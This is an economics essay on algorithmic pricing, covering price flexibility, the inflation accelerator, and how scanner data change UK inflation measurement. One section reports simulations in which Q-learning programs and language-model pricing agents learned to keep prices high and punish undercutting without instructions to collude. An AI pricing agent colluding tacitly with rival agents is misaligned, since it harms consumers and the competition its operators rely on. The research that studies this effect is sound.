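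Spending depends on the real interest rate, which depends on inflation, so Bhattarai and colleagues add a central bank that sets interest rates. In this model, flexible prices can still steady output after a fall in demand, but lower prices do not revive spending by themselves. Inflation drops further when prices are flexible, so the central bank cuts its rate further, and cheaper borrowing revives spending.

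### When falling prices deepen a slump

De Long and Summers (1986), in *Is Increased Price Flexibility Stabilizing?*, argued that more flexible prices can make the economy less stable. Lower prices raise output, but expectations of further price falls reduce it by raising the real interest rate. A loan at 1 percent interest costs 3 percent in real terms if people expect prices to fall by 2 percent. In their simulations, more flexible prices and wages could well have made American output more variable. Irving Fisher and John Maynard Keynes had made similar arguments between the wars.

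Bhattarai and colleagues derived the condition that separates the two cases. If the central bank reacts only to inflation, and spending responds to real interest rates with a standard strength, their formula becomes

output loss = *S* × *A* / (*A* + *κ* × (*φ* − *ρ*)), where *A* = (1 − *ρ*) × (1 − *βρ*)

- *S* is the output that a fall in demand would cost if prices never changed.
- *κ* is the slope of the Phillips curve against the output gap, and *β* is the discount factor, as before.
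- *ρ* is the share of the fall in demand that remains a quarter later.
- *φ* is the number of percentage points by which the central bank cuts its rate when inflation falls by one point.

More flexible prices raise *κ*, which makes the output loss smaller if *φ* is larger than *ρ* and larger if *φ* is smaller than *ρ*. The table shows the loss from a shock that would reduce output by 1 percent if prices were fixed, with *ρ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.99.

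| Slope *κ* | Central bank cuts 1.5 points per point of inflation | Policy rate cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed prices) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.025 | 0.70% | 1.9% |
| 0.030 | 0.66% | 2.4% |
| 0.040 | 0.60% | 4.3% |

In the most realistic row of the earlier sacrifice-ratio table, prices adjust faster for a quarter of spending, which raises the slope from 0.025 to 0.030. This barely matters when the central bank is active, but when the policy rate is stuck, the loss grows by about half a percent of output. Inflation during the slump is then 1.4 points a year below normal instead of 0.9, and the real interest rate is correspondingly higher.

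Economists call this result the paradox of flexibility. Each firm cuts its price to sell more, but when all firms do this and the central bank cannot respond, they sell less.

The policy rate usually gets stuck because it cannot fall much below zero, as in the United States for several years after 2008. The condition can also fail at higher interest rates, if a central bank puts too much weight on output and too little on inflation. Bhattarai and colleagues find that American policy since the Second World War has generally responded strongly enough, with the 1970s as a possible exception.

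The results depend heavily on how long people expect the slump to last. If half of the fall in demand disappears each quarter, instead of a fifth, a stuck policy rate produces a loss of about 1.05 percent at a slope of 0.025 and 1.06 percent at 0.030. If only a fifth disappears each quarter, the formula gives an infinite loss at a slope of about 0.052. No economy behaves like that, and governments would probably step in well before losses became extreme, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

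Gorodnichenko applied this argument to online retail in 2018. He noted that sticky prices help an economy avoid a deflationary spiral, and feared that e-commerce would weaken this protection when interest rates were already low and central banks had little room to cut them.

Debt can make the problem worse. *Debt, Deleveraging, and the Liquidity Trap* (Eggertsson and Krugman, 2012) describes a slump that begins when lenders force heavily indebted households to repay. Those households cut their spending, and the policy rate cannot fall far enough to get others to spend more. Prices fall while the amounts borrowers owe stay fixed, so their debts grow in real terms and they cut spending again.

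The cabinet maker could face the same difficulty. If it owes a bank £50,000 and its software cuts the price of a cabinet from £1,000 to £980, its debt rises from the value of 50 cabinets to the value of about 51.

Pricing software should have less effect on households' debts, because it does not directly change wages. A family whose pay stays the same can repay its mortgage as easily as before, and cheaper groceries help. Eggertsson and Krugman warned in a 2011 draft, quoted in *Krugman and Eggertsson on why more spending may make sense*, that in such a slump "flexible wages increase unemployment". With wages still sticky, the debt problem would probably affect firms more than families. Eichenbaum's *Discussion of "Debt, Deleveraging and the Liquidity Trap"* (2011) also points out that the model assumes the change in the debt limit and which households face it, without explaining either.

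The evidence from the 1930s is disputed. Sumner criticised De Long and Summers's account of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a 1933 American law that let industries agree on minimum prices. In *Price-Level "Flexibility" and the Coming of the New Deal*, De Long and Summers conceded that his criticism had some merit and said they would now stress President Roosevelt's abandonment of deflationary policy. Their concession fits the later theory, in which the effect of flexible prices depends on policy.

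### Shocks to supply

Bhattarai and colleagues find that flexible prices always make output more variable when the shock comes from supply, however the central bank behaves. Suppose a new machine lets every cabinet maker produce more at the same cost. If prices are sticky, inflation hardly changes and the central bank has little reason to cut interest rates, so customers buy about as many cabinets as before. If prices are flexible, inflation drops, the central bank cuts rates and output rises. After a fall in productivity, inflation rises, the central bank raises rates and output falls further than it would with sticky prices.

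If the central bank responds too weakly, a productivity gain lowers output because people expect prices to fall, which raises the real interest rate. More flexible prices also make this drop in output larger.

Larger swings in output are not always harmful. When productivity rises, output should rise too, and sticky prices delay that increase. But the larger swings are harmful when output falls because firms with market power have raised their profit margins. Faster repricing also shortens the time that identical firms spend charging different prices by accident, so each point of inflation volatility does less damage.

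Bhattarai and colleagues fitted a larger model to American data from 1966 to 2004, then removed price stickiness while keeping the same shocks. The standard deviation of annualised output growth rose from 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points, and to 4.4 when they also made wages fully flexible. The policy rate never reached zero in those years, so supply shocks account for the increase. De Long and Summers had obtained a similar result, but in their model demand shocks caused the increase and flexible prices made supply shocks less disruptive.

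Shocks to profit margins are important in the estimate by Bhattarai and colleagues, but other economists doubt that they are as large as these models imply. Gorodnichenko explains that models with a flat Phillips curve attribute most inflation to changes in margins because little else in them can move prices. He adds that online retailers' margins are too thin to vary that much. Bhattarai and colleagues tried versions in which these shocks were up to 100 times smaller, or absent, and still found that flexibility made output less stable. The published version (2018) extends the theoretical results to a model in which firms also use outdated information.

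Even if the model is right, pricing software would cause only a small part of the rise from 2.2 to 2.9 points. The 2.9 figure is for an economy in which every price is flexible, while algorithms have probably added only one or two percentage points to the average share of prices that change each month.

### British inflation when prices are flexible

Petrella, Santoro and Winkelmann (2025), in *Inflation and price flexibility*, studied the price records behind Britain's consumer price index from 1996 to 2024. For each month they estimated how far prices were from firms' ideal prices, and how the chance of a price change depended on that distance. From these estimates they calculated how much a small shock to every firm's ideal price would immediately move the price level.

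By this measure, British prices were on average nearly twice as flexible as the frequency of price changes alone suggests, because the most outdated prices were the most likely to change. Flexibility peaked between 2008 and 2011 at more than 50 percent above its earlier level. It had halved by 2016 and peaked again after 2020.

Inflation was about twice as volatile when prices were most flexible as when they were least flexible, and the effects of shocks faded sooner. According to the paper's abstract, the half-life of inflation, the time in which half of a shock's effect disappears, is 50 percent shorter when flexibility is high. In the detailed estimates, it is nearly 50 percent longer when flexibility is low, which implies that it is only about a third shorter when flexibility is high.

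Some of the extra volatility probably came from the shocks themselves. Prices were most flexible from 2009 to 2012 and in the years after 2021, when large shocks also pushed many firms to reprice. Petrella and colleagues acknowledge that changes in flexibility may reflect the size and type of shocks.

Their results give little support to the idea that software made British prices more flexible. Flexibility halved between 2011 and 2016, while online shopping was growing. Between 2019 and 2022, prices moved much further from their ideal levels, which could explain the surge without much rise in the probability of changing a price at a given distance. Cheaper repricing should have raised that probability. However, the data exclude prices that the statistical office collects centrally, which may include those of many sellers that use algorithms.

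When prices were flexible, Bank of England forecasts also underestimated inflation six quarters ahead, by about 1.9 percentage points on average, while errors at average flexibility were not statistically significant. The bias predated the pandemic. Petrella and colleagues' correction, using only data available in June 2021, would have put inflation near 4 percent at the end of the forecast period, when the Bank expected a return to its 2 percent target. Flexible prices should also make shocks fade faster, so they cannot fully explain errors so far ahead, and new shocks probably kept arriving.

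### The inflation accelerator

Inflation and repricing can reinforce each other. When inflation is high, a fixed price becomes too low sooner, so firms change more of their prices, and most of those changes are increases. *The Inflation Accelerator* (Blanco, Boar and colleagues, 2026) measures how strong this feedback is.

Suppose that 10 percent of prices change each month and the average change is an increase of 5 percent, so monthly inflation is 0.5 percent. A cost shock then adds 0.1 points. If every extra 0.1 points leads firms to reprice another 1 percent of products, and those prices also rise by 5 percent, inflation rises by another 0.05 points. That leads to more repricing, which adds 0.025 points, and so on, for a total increase of 0.2 points. In a calm economy, price increases and cuts nearly cancel, so the average change is smaller. If it is an increase of only 1 percent, the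 same shock raises inflation by a total of 0.11 points.

In the model by Blanco and colleagues, each firm sells many products and chooses how many prices to change, but not which ones. When the model is fitted to American data from 1962 to 2023, the slope of the Phillips curve, measured against firms' costs, ranges from 0.02 when inflation is low, as in the 1990s, to 0.13 in the 1970s and 1980s. Without the feedback between inflation and the frequency of price changes, more frequent price changes would have raised the slope only to 0.04. The sacrifice ratio falls from about 2.5 to 0.5 as inflation rises, so lowering inflation from 10 to 9 percent reduces output much less than lowering it from 3 to 2 percent.

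The accelerator therefore makes inflation less stable but also allows it to be reduced with less lost output. Its strength also depends on policy. In the estimated model, the same cost shock raises inflation much more in 1980, after loose policy had let inflation reach 11.7 percent, than in 1995, when inflation was 2.8 percent.

Like Montag and Villar's model, this one predicts a smaller rise in repricing after 2020 than the one that occurred. Survey evidence does suggest that firms have become more responsive to conditions. In CEPR's *Why inflation may respond faster to big shocks* (2026), Bunn and co-authors report that since 2023, 54 percent of British firms have described their pricing as state-dependent, up from 44 percent. The survey does not show whether software or the experience of high inflation caused the change.

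### When repricing costs almost nothing

In Blanco and colleagues' model, a lower cost of changing prices at first strengthens the accelerator, because it makes the frequency of price changes more sensitive to inflation. This stops when repricing is so cheap that every price changes each quarter, because the frequency then cannot rise further. The table shows the share of prices that change in a quarter, calculated from their equation and parameter values.

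| Cost of changing prices | Inflation of 2% | Inflation of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 26% | 37% |
| Half | 27% | 41% |
| One tenth | 32% | 54% |
| One hundredth | 47% | 81% |
| One thousandth | 73% | 100% |

The gap between the two columns grows from 11 to 34 points as the cost falls to one hundredth of the estimate, and shrinks only when the cost falls further. A grocer that has electronic labels but still holds most prices for months could therefore respond more strongly to a surge in inflation than one with paper labels.

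Hotels may already be beyond that point, although this is an inference, not a result from Blanco and colleagues' model. A hotel that resets its rates every day, with its costs among the software's inputs, has no backlog of overdue increases. A rise in energy costs reaches its rates the next morning, and higher inflation cannot make it reprice much more often. Inflation in an economy of such firms would jump with each shock and then stop. Blanco and colleagues found that the accelerator stayed as strong when they added shocks to individual products, which give firms other reasons to change prices, but they did not combine those shocks with nearly free repricing.

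For years, prices in most of the economy will probably be more flexible than those of a grocer with paper labels but less flexible than those of a hotel. If so, inflation would be no more volatile than before while it stayed low, but it could rise faster in the next surge.

### Sellers that react together

Software can also make sellers change prices together when they have no good reason to. Suppose 10,000 shops each misjudge their best price by 5 percent in a typical week. If the mistakes are independent, they nearly cancel, and the average price is off by about 0.05 percent. If the shops use similar programs and a tenth of the variance in their errors is shared, the average price is typically off by about 1.6 percent. An error of that size would show up in monthly inflation, and a central bank could mistake it for a change in demand.

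Pricing programs that track each other can also push a price far from any sensible level. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for the textbook *The Making of a Fly*. One seller kept its price at about 0.998 times its rival's, and the rival kept its own at about 1.27 times the first seller's, so each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 percent. The higher price reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened.

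Such a spiral can happen only if the product of the two multiples exceeds 1, there is no price ceiling, and the sellers do not need to make a sale. A kettle shop that raised its price by 27 percent a day would lose its customers to other shops within a week, so such spirals are unlikely to affect inflation.

Undercutting is more common and produces cycles. If two kettle shops take turns undercutting each other by £1, the price falls from £30 to the £24 floor in six steps. One of them then returns to £30, and the other follows at £29. The price never settles, but its average stays near £27 until the cost of a kettle changes. Petrol stations in some Australian cities followed similar cycles long before modern pricing software. Price-cutting between Norwegian supermarkets could produce them too. Cycles in different towns and products largely cancel out in the national average.

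Shared data are a more plausible source of instability than spirals or cycles. If thousands of sellers use the same forecasting tool and it wrongly forecasts a lasting rise in demand after one warm week, they will raise prices together and later cut them together. This could happen with rents, since many American landlords use rent-setting software. But with twelve-month leases that start throughout the year, a forecasting error that lasts a month reaches only about a twelfth of tenants.

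## Whether algorithms raise the price level

A forecasting error that makes landlords raise rents one month will make them cut rents later. Weaker competition could instead leave prices permanently higher, but that does not mean inflation would stay higher too.

Suppose the cost of a kettle rises by 2 percent a year, and new software lets every shop raise its markup, the ratio of price to cost, by 3 percent over three years.

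| Year | Cost | Markup | Price | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £20.00 | 1.500 | £30.00 | |
| 1 | £20.40 | 1.515 | £30.91 | 3% |
| 2 | £20.81 | 1.530 | £31.84 | 3% |
| 3 | £21.22 | 1.545 | £32.79 | 3% |
| 4 | £21.65 | 1.545 | £33.45 | 2% |
| 5 | £22.08 | 1.545 | £34.12 | 2% |

Inflation is about one percentage point higher for three years and then returns to 2 percent, while kettles stay 3 percent more expensive than they would have been. Lombardelli and Patel note that successive innovations in how firms use customer data could raise inflation for longer. But markups would have to grow by 35 percent to add a point to inflation every year for 30 years, and shops would then be selling kettles for twice what the kettles cost them. Rivals would have strong reasons to undercut those shops long before that.

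### Learning not to compete

Fast repricing can make price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two kettle shops both charge a high price and earn £600 a week each. A shop that undercuts the other earns £900 a week until its rival cuts too, and both earn £500 a week during the price war that follows. If the rival's manager checks prices every four weeks, the first shop gains £1,200, and the price war must last 12 weeks to cancel that gain. If a program checks every hour, the gain is about £1.80, and a three-hour price war cancels it.

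Competition lawyers call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high in this way without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs can learn to do this by trial and error. The study simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, in which a program scores each price by the profit it brings. Each program chose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the level that would maximise the sellers' joint profit. It could see what both sellers had charged in the previous period. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time.

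Across a wide range of learning settings, profits were 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum. If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices or made them give little weight to future profits, so the high prices depended on the prospect of retaliation. With three or four sellers, the extra profit was smaller but still substantial.

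In a typical setting the programs took 850,000 periods to settle down, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices started rising much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulated market first. But the time needed is a good reason to doubt that this kind of program has raised many real prices.

Language models need much less practice. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and co-authors (2026) had language models set prices in simulated markets without instructions to collude, and the models quickly charged more than the competitive price. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions had a large effect on how high prices went, and part of the explanation was that the models avoided starting price wars.

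Real sellers differ from one another more than simulated ones do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most earlier studies matched identical or nearly identical programs in very simple markets. In its model, high prices are harder to sustain when one seller gives less weight to future profits, because that seller has more to gain from undercutting now. For example, a shop that must clear its stock this week has little reason to fear a price war next month.

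### When costs rise in the simulation

Most of these simulations keep costs constant. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar, 2025) adds inflation. Its two sellers use a version of Q-learning that replaces the table of scores with a neural network. At random moments, their costs change at rates drawn from ten countries' monthly inflation records between 2000 and 2015, and customers' willingness to pay changes at the same rate. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 50 times.

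Profits averaged 27 percent of the way from the competitive level to the joint maximum without inflation and 32 percent with it, a small effect by the study's classification. In both cases the sellers most often charged about 60 percent above cost, and their prices clustered more tightly around that level with inflation.

The programs had mostly not learned to retaliate. When the researchers forced one seller down to the competitive price, the other cut its own price in only 2 of the 50 runs. Tinoco and colleagues suspect that prices were high because the programs had failed to learn that slightly undercutting a rival is profitable. Such high prices are fragile, since a firm with better software could take its rival's customers.

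Researchers can use a simulation to test whether a particular program ends up charging high prices in a particular market, and how changing one feature affects the result, but not to learn how many firms use such a program or whether a manager would overrule it. This simulation also provides limited evidence about inflation because each program chose a percentage to add to its current cost, so every cost increase automatically reached the price at once. Results also varied a lot with the settings, and adding sellers made the market much more competitive.

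### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market covers German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the prices of all stations from 2016 to 2018. No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures shifted abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price each day, the average size of the changes and how quickly it reacted to rivals. About 30 percent of stations met the test, most of them in mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

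Adopters might have raised their margins even without the software, for example if a new manager bought it and also ran the station better. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices help stations install new technology. This method works only if the brands that encouraged adoption did not change their pricing in other ways at the same time.

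| Stations | Change in margin over wholesale cost |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 cents a litre (about 9%) |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No significant change |
| Two-station markets where one adopted | No change |
| Two-station markets where both adopted | +3.2 cents a litre (about 38%) |

Stations without competitors did not gain, which suggests that the software did not raise margins by predicting demand better. Margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

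The exact estimates have changed between versions more than the overall pattern has. An early working paper by Assad and co-authors found that margins rose 28 percent where both stations in a two-station market had adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), who also worked on the paper, describe the final version in an article that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The final version uses four signs of adoption instead of three and finds that about 20 percent of stations adopted. It estimates that margins rose roughly 15 percent for adopters in general and almost 40 percent where every station in a two- or three-station market adopted.

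A given percentage increase in margins raises pump prices by a much smaller percentage, because most of the price of petrol is tax and wholesale cost. Pump prices rose by about 0.6 cents a litre on average at stations that adopted algorithmic pricing, and by 4 cents where both stations in a two-station market adopted it. If a litre costs €1.35, those increases are 0.4 and 3 percent. If petrol makes up 3 percent of household spending, a 4-cent rise at every station in the country would raise consumer prices by 0.09 percent, and only once.

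Rents take a much larger share of household budgets. Marty and Warin (2025) describe lawsuits alleging that the rent-setting software RealPage pushed American rents at least 5 percent above market rates by using private data from competing landlords. If that were true of a quarter of apartments, average rents would be about 1.25 percent higher.

### Fast sellers and slow ones

Algorithms can also raise prices without learning to collude. Suppose each of two shops sells 160 − 10 × (its own price) + 8 × (its rival's price) kettles a week, and each kettle costs the shop £20. If they choose their prices at the same time, both charge £30. Now one shop buys a program that resets its price every hour to the most profitable response to its rival's, while the other still sets its price once a week. Whenever the slow shop cuts its price by £1, the program cuts by 40p, so a price cut wins the slow shop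 fewer customers than before, and it earns more by charging above £30.

| | Both choose at the same time | One reprices hourly, one weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shop's price | £30.00 | £32.35 |
| Fast shop's price | £30.00 | £30.94 |
| Slow shop's weekly profit | £1,000 | £1,038 |
| Fast shop's weekly profit | £1,000 | £1,197 |

Both shops charge more than they would without the algorithm, but the shop that uses it charges less than the other. A shopper comparing the two might wrongly conclude that algorithms lower prices.

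*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) sets out the theory behind this example and reports prices that fit it. The paper uses hourly prices from the five largest online retailers of allergy medicines. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one repriced daily, and two repriced early every Sunday. For the same products, the daily repricer charged 10 percent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly repricers charged about 30 percent more.

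Slow retailers may also charge more because their customers are loyal or rarely compare prices, and a comparison of five companies cannot rule this out. To estimate the effect on the whole market, Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data and calculated what prices would be if all five retailers set them simultaneously. They estimated that average prices were 5 percent higher with the algorithms. This estimate depends on the model because they did not observe prices before the retailers adopted the software. If algorithms raised prices by 5 percent across a third of consumer spending over ten years, they would add about 0.17 percentage points to annual inflation.

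Their model also suggests that the gap between fast and slow sellers may last, because each firm earns more when its repricing speed differs from its rivals'. If all sellers used programs that respond to one another's prices, even simple rules could support prices as high as a cartel's. Brown and MacKay add that algorithms may make explicit cartels less likely, because sellers that already earn more from ordinary competition have less to lose when a cartel breaks down.

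### Knowing what customers will pay

Better information about customers can move the average price in either direction. Suppose 100 people want a kettle that costs the shop £20. Half would pay up to £30 and half up to £26. A shop with a single price makes the most profit at £26, where it sells to everyone. If it could charge each person their limit, the average price would rise to £28. But if 70 of the 100 would pay up to £30 and the rest up to £26, the most profitable single price is £30, and 30 people don't buy. With personalised prices, those 30 would buy at £26 and the average price would fall to £28.80.

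The effect on prices also depends on competition. A new seller can send vouchers to an established rival's loyal customers and force it to cut its prices. Marty and Warin warn of a "loyalty penalty" in markets where customers rarely switch. British regulators have found one in telecoms and insurance, where long-standing customers often pay steadily rising rates while new ones get discounts.

Markups grew faster at American listed companies that moved further into AI pricing. Adams and colleagues compared 2010 with 2023 and found that each additional percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs was associated with 0.26 percent more growth in its markup over the 13 years. For a firm with a 15 percent share, about Amazon's level, that would be about 4 percent. The link came entirely from the middle third of firms by size, with no significant relationship among small or large firms.

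The result is a correlation. Firms with rising margins can more easily afford data scientists, and firms that later adopted AI pricing already had somewhat higher markups in 2010. The study also measures the markup as sales divided by the cost of goods sold, so a grocer that used software to waste less food would show a higher markup even if it never raised a price.

### Savings and search tools

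Algorithms can lower prices by cutting costs. Savagar and colleagues suggest that better pricing could reduce waste of perishable goods and improve stock management, which would soften the effect of energy shocks on food prices. Hotels and airlines can also spread their fixed costs over more customers. If a hotel costs £6,000 a night to run however many guests it has, cutting prices on quiet nights to fill 75 rooms instead of 60 lowers the cost per room from £100 to £80. These savings, like a higher markup, change the price level once.

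Customers also use software to find cheaper sellers. Price-comparison sites make this easier, and Lombardelli and Patel expect AI shopping assistants to do the same, although mainly for people who are comfortable using them. However much a shop knows about its customers, it cannot raise its markup far if they check every rival.

### Twenty years of British hotel prices

British hotels now reprice far more often than in 2005, yet their prices have risen about as much as those of services with less dynamic pricing. Lombardelli and Patel conclude that firms so far use algorithmic pricing more to manage capacity than to raise prices.

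The comparison rules out a large effect but not a small one. Suppose the price of other services rose by 80 percent over the twenty years. If software had added an extra 5 percent to hotel prices, they would have risen by 89 percent, which would still look broadly similar on a chart. Spread over two decades, the extra 5 percent would have added about a quarter of a point a year to hotel inflation. Comparing hotels online also became much easier over the period, which may have held prices down while better software pushed them up.

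## Measuring inflation and forming expectations when prices keep moving

A price index can track hotel prices well over twenty years but measure any single month poorly, because statistical offices record most prices only once a month. *Dynamic pricing as a challenge for Consumer Price Statistics* (Blaudow and Burg, 2017) describes a typical system, that of Germany's Federal Statistical Office. Staff collect more than 300,000 prices a month for about 600 types of goods and services, usually one price per product. The office compares each price with an earlier price of the same product, averages the changes within each category, and gives more weight to categories on which households spend more.

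Suppose the hotel with two prices charges £110 on half the days each month and £90 on the rest, and a price collector checks the rate on one day.

| Month | Average price | Price on the collection day | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | £100 | £90 | |
| February | £100 | £110 | +22% |
| March | £100 | £110 | 0% |
| April | £100 | £90 | −18% |

Most of this noise cancels out in a large sample. If 400 hotels set prices this way independently of one another, their average on any one day is typically about 50p away from £100. But a concert or a public holiday fills every hotel in a city at once, and sampling more hotels on the same night does not average out that effect.

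Air fares show how much the day on which prices are collected can matter. Before the British inflation figures for December 2025 came out, analysts did not know whether the statistical office had collected fares on 9 or 16 December. According to MNI (2026), a financial news service, they expected fares to rise 14 to 30 percent on the month if the date was the 9th and 30 to 60 percent if it was the 16th. If air fares made up 0.7 percent of the basket, the gap between the midpoints of those ranges would change overall inflation by about 0.16 percentage points.

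Noise of this kind fades over a year or two, but a change in pricing patterns can bias the index permanently. Suppose the collector always checks the hotel on a quiet day, when it charges £90, and its average price is £100. The recorded price is too low, but recorded inflation is right as long as the gap between the two prices stays the same. If new software then charges £85 on quiet days and £115 on busy ones, the index records a fall of 5.6 percent, although the average is still £100.

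To measure how many products could cause problems for the German price index, Blaudow and Burg used a program to collect the prices of 2,680 products at 14 German online shops every hour between December 2016 and March 2017. Over those three months, 43 percent of the products never changed price, while 12 percent changed price more than 15 times. Many of the changes were tiny. One product changed price 1,304 times, but the standard deviation of its price was only 2 percent of the average. Blaudow and Burg considered a product a risk to the index if its price changed more than once a month on average and had a standard deviation above 5 percent of the average. One product in five met both conditions, and four of the 14 shops sold about three quarters of these products. Online shops then had a weight of about 5 percent in the index, so the risky products made up roughly 1 percent of it.

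The share is probably higher now. Hansen's analysis of 2019 prices for the same office, *Dynamische Preissetzung im Onlinehandel* (2020), describes dynamic pricing as increasingly common in online retail and warns that monthly price collection captures only part of it.

### Personalised prices and the representative price

Even a collector who checked a price every hour would not know what each customer paid. Suppose 100 people buy a kettle with a list price of £30. Sixty pay the full price and 40 use a £4 voucher, so the average price paid is £28.40. The table shows two possible outcomes for the next month.

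| Change | List price | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more customers receive the voucher | £30 | £27.60 (−2.8%) |
| 30 full-price customers buy elsewhere | £30 | £27.71 (−2.4%) |

When more customers receive the voucher, some people pay less, but an index of list prices does not capture the drop. When full-price customers leave, the average price falls because the mix of buyers has changed, even though nobody pays a different price for the kettle. Neither the list price nor the average price is an accurate measure in both cases.

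Statisticians face the same problem with products. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) treats different varieties of apple separately, because a switch from 60p apples to 40p apples would otherwise look like a price cut. It cannot separate customers in the same way, because the sales records it receives from supermarkets contain no information about shoppers.

Personalised prices also mean that people buying the same product can face different inflation rates. If one household loses its kettle voucher and another gains one, the first pays 15 percent more and the second 13 percent less, while the average price stays the same. Lombardelli and Patel warn that overall measures may stop reflecting what households experience. Since 2023 the ONS has published separate cost indices for different types of household. These can reflect differences in what households buy, but not in what they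 pay for the same product, because the ONS doesn't know who paid which price.

### Prices from the till

In March 2026 the ONS began using supermarket scanner data in its inflation statistics, starting with the figures for February. *Supermarket scanner data bring step change in measurement of inflation* (Hardie, 2026) reports that about 300 million price points a month replaced 25,000 that collectors had recorded in shops. The data cover about half of the grocery market, and collectors still record prices for the rest.

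For each product, the ONS adds up the money spent in the first three full weeks of the month and divides it by the number sold. Its methodology article gives the example of a box of grapes that costs £2, or £1 with a loyalty card. If one shopper pays £2 and another pays £1, the recorded price is £1.50. A price collector would have recorded £2, because nobody could tell how many shoppers used the card. The ONS also divides prices by weight, so a smaller pack at the same price counts as a price increase.

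Using quantities creates its own problem when prices go up and down. Suppose a household splits its spending equally between coffee and tea. Coffee goes on sale at half price for a month and the household stocks up, so coffee takes 80 percent of its spending. The next month the price returns to normal, but the household still has plenty of coffee, so coffee takes only 20 percent. An index that links each month to the one before gives the price cut a weight of 65 percent, the average of 50 and 80, and the increase a weight of only 50 percent. The index ends up 10 percent below its starting point, although both prices are back where they began.

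To limit this error, the ONS (2026) uses a method called GEKS-Törnqvist:

index from month 0 to month *t* = geometric average of *T*(0, *l*) × *T*(*l*, *t*) over every month *l* in a 25-month window

Here *T*(*a*, *b*) is the average price change between months *a* and *b*, with each product weighted by its average share of spending in those months. Only one of the 25 routes from before the coffee sale to after it runs through the sale month, so the error shrinks from 10 percent to about 0.4 percent. Reducing this error matters more as software makes temporary price changes more common.

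The ONS estimated that using scanner data would have lowered the measured annual rate of consumer price inflation by 0.03 percentage points on average, but raised it in some periods.

| Year | Average change in annual inflation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.03 |
| 2021 | +0.04 |
| 2022 | −0.07 |
| 2023 | −0.09 |
| 2024 | −0.06 |
| 2025, to June | +0.01 |

The ONS thinks discounts explain much of the pattern. Supermarkets cut back on promotions early in the pandemic, so the prices people paid rose more than list prices. From 2022, shoppers may have used loyalty discounts more or switched to products whose prices were rising more slowly.

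In the ONS figures, the 0.03-point reduction is an average that also covers years before 2022, and scanner data would have lowered inflation in 2022 to 2024. These figures do not support Lombardelli and Patel's statements that the reduction is the average for January 2022 to June 2025 and that scanner data would have raised inflation by about 0.1 points when food inflation was especially high.

Groceries make up 12 to 15 percent of the basket, and the scanner data cover only half of them. An effect of 0.09 points on overall inflation in 2023 therefore implies that inflation in the groceries covered was more than a percentage point lower than collectors had measured.

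British supermarkets are only experimenting with electronic shelf labels, so scanner data have improved measurement in a sector where software still changes few prices within the month. For hotels the ONS made a smaller change, collecting rates six weeks ahead for two nights a month instead of one. If prices on the two nights vary independently, this should cut the noise by about 30 percent. The ONS also stopped collecting rates one day ahead, partly to save money, as Gooding (2026) explains in *Impact analysis drop-in session*. Rooms were often already sold out by then, which had shrunk the sample. The index is therefore steadier, but it no longer includes last-minute rates, which hotel software probably changes most.

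The move to scanner data makes price stickiness harder to study. The ONS has stopped publishing the individual food and drink price records that economists used to measure how often prices change. A three-week average price would not replace them, because it can change when more shoppers use a discount even if the shop has not changed any prices.

### Estimating inflation before the official figures

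Scanner data do not give central banks an early warning. The ONS uses three weeks of sales partly because a fourth would leave it only two working days to calculate and check the figures. Prices scraped from websites arrive within a day, and several central banks use them to estimate current inflation (nowcasting).

In *Tracking inflation on a daily basis*, Alvarez and Lein (2020) built a daily price index for Switzerland from the scraped prices of about 75,000 products at six retailers. These products covered about a quarter of the consumer basket, and official figures covered the rest. They updated the spending weights with debit card data. In 2019 the index stayed close to the official one, partly because it contained so much official data, but the scraped prices also matched the official figures for the categories they replaced.

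Alvarez and Lein's daily index fell by about 0.4 percent as soon as Switzerland went into lockdown on 16 March 2020. They estimate that this information was available about six weeks before the official figures. However, this evidence comes from only one large shock. Their index normally fluctuated around the official one, so a small movement in a quiet month would be hard to interpret.

Online prices can also overstate how much prices in shops move. Laskowski (2022), in *Differences between Online Prices and the Consumer Prices Index*, compared daily prices of 9,977 stationery products on two German websites with the official index from 2019 to 2021. The online prices were more volatile than the index and reacted directly to market events. SUERF's *What micro price data teach us about the inflation process* notes that a website may also tailor its price to the visitor's location or device.

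### What shoppers notice

Households form inflation expectations largely from the prices of things they buy often, such as food and fuel, and they notice price rises more than price falls. Lombardelli and Patel argue that more volatile prices could therefore raise perceived inflation even if average prices do not change. They are most concerned about food prices, which strongly affect expectations and which many firms already change weekly or daily.

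Suppose the price of a pack of coffee alternates each week between £4 and £5, so that it averages £4.50 over the year. A shopper who gives full weight to each £1 rise but only half weight to each £1 fall would feel that coffee had become 50p more expensive each fortnight. The feeling could not grow indefinitely, since the shopper still pays £4 every other week, but each extra price swing gives it another chance to form.

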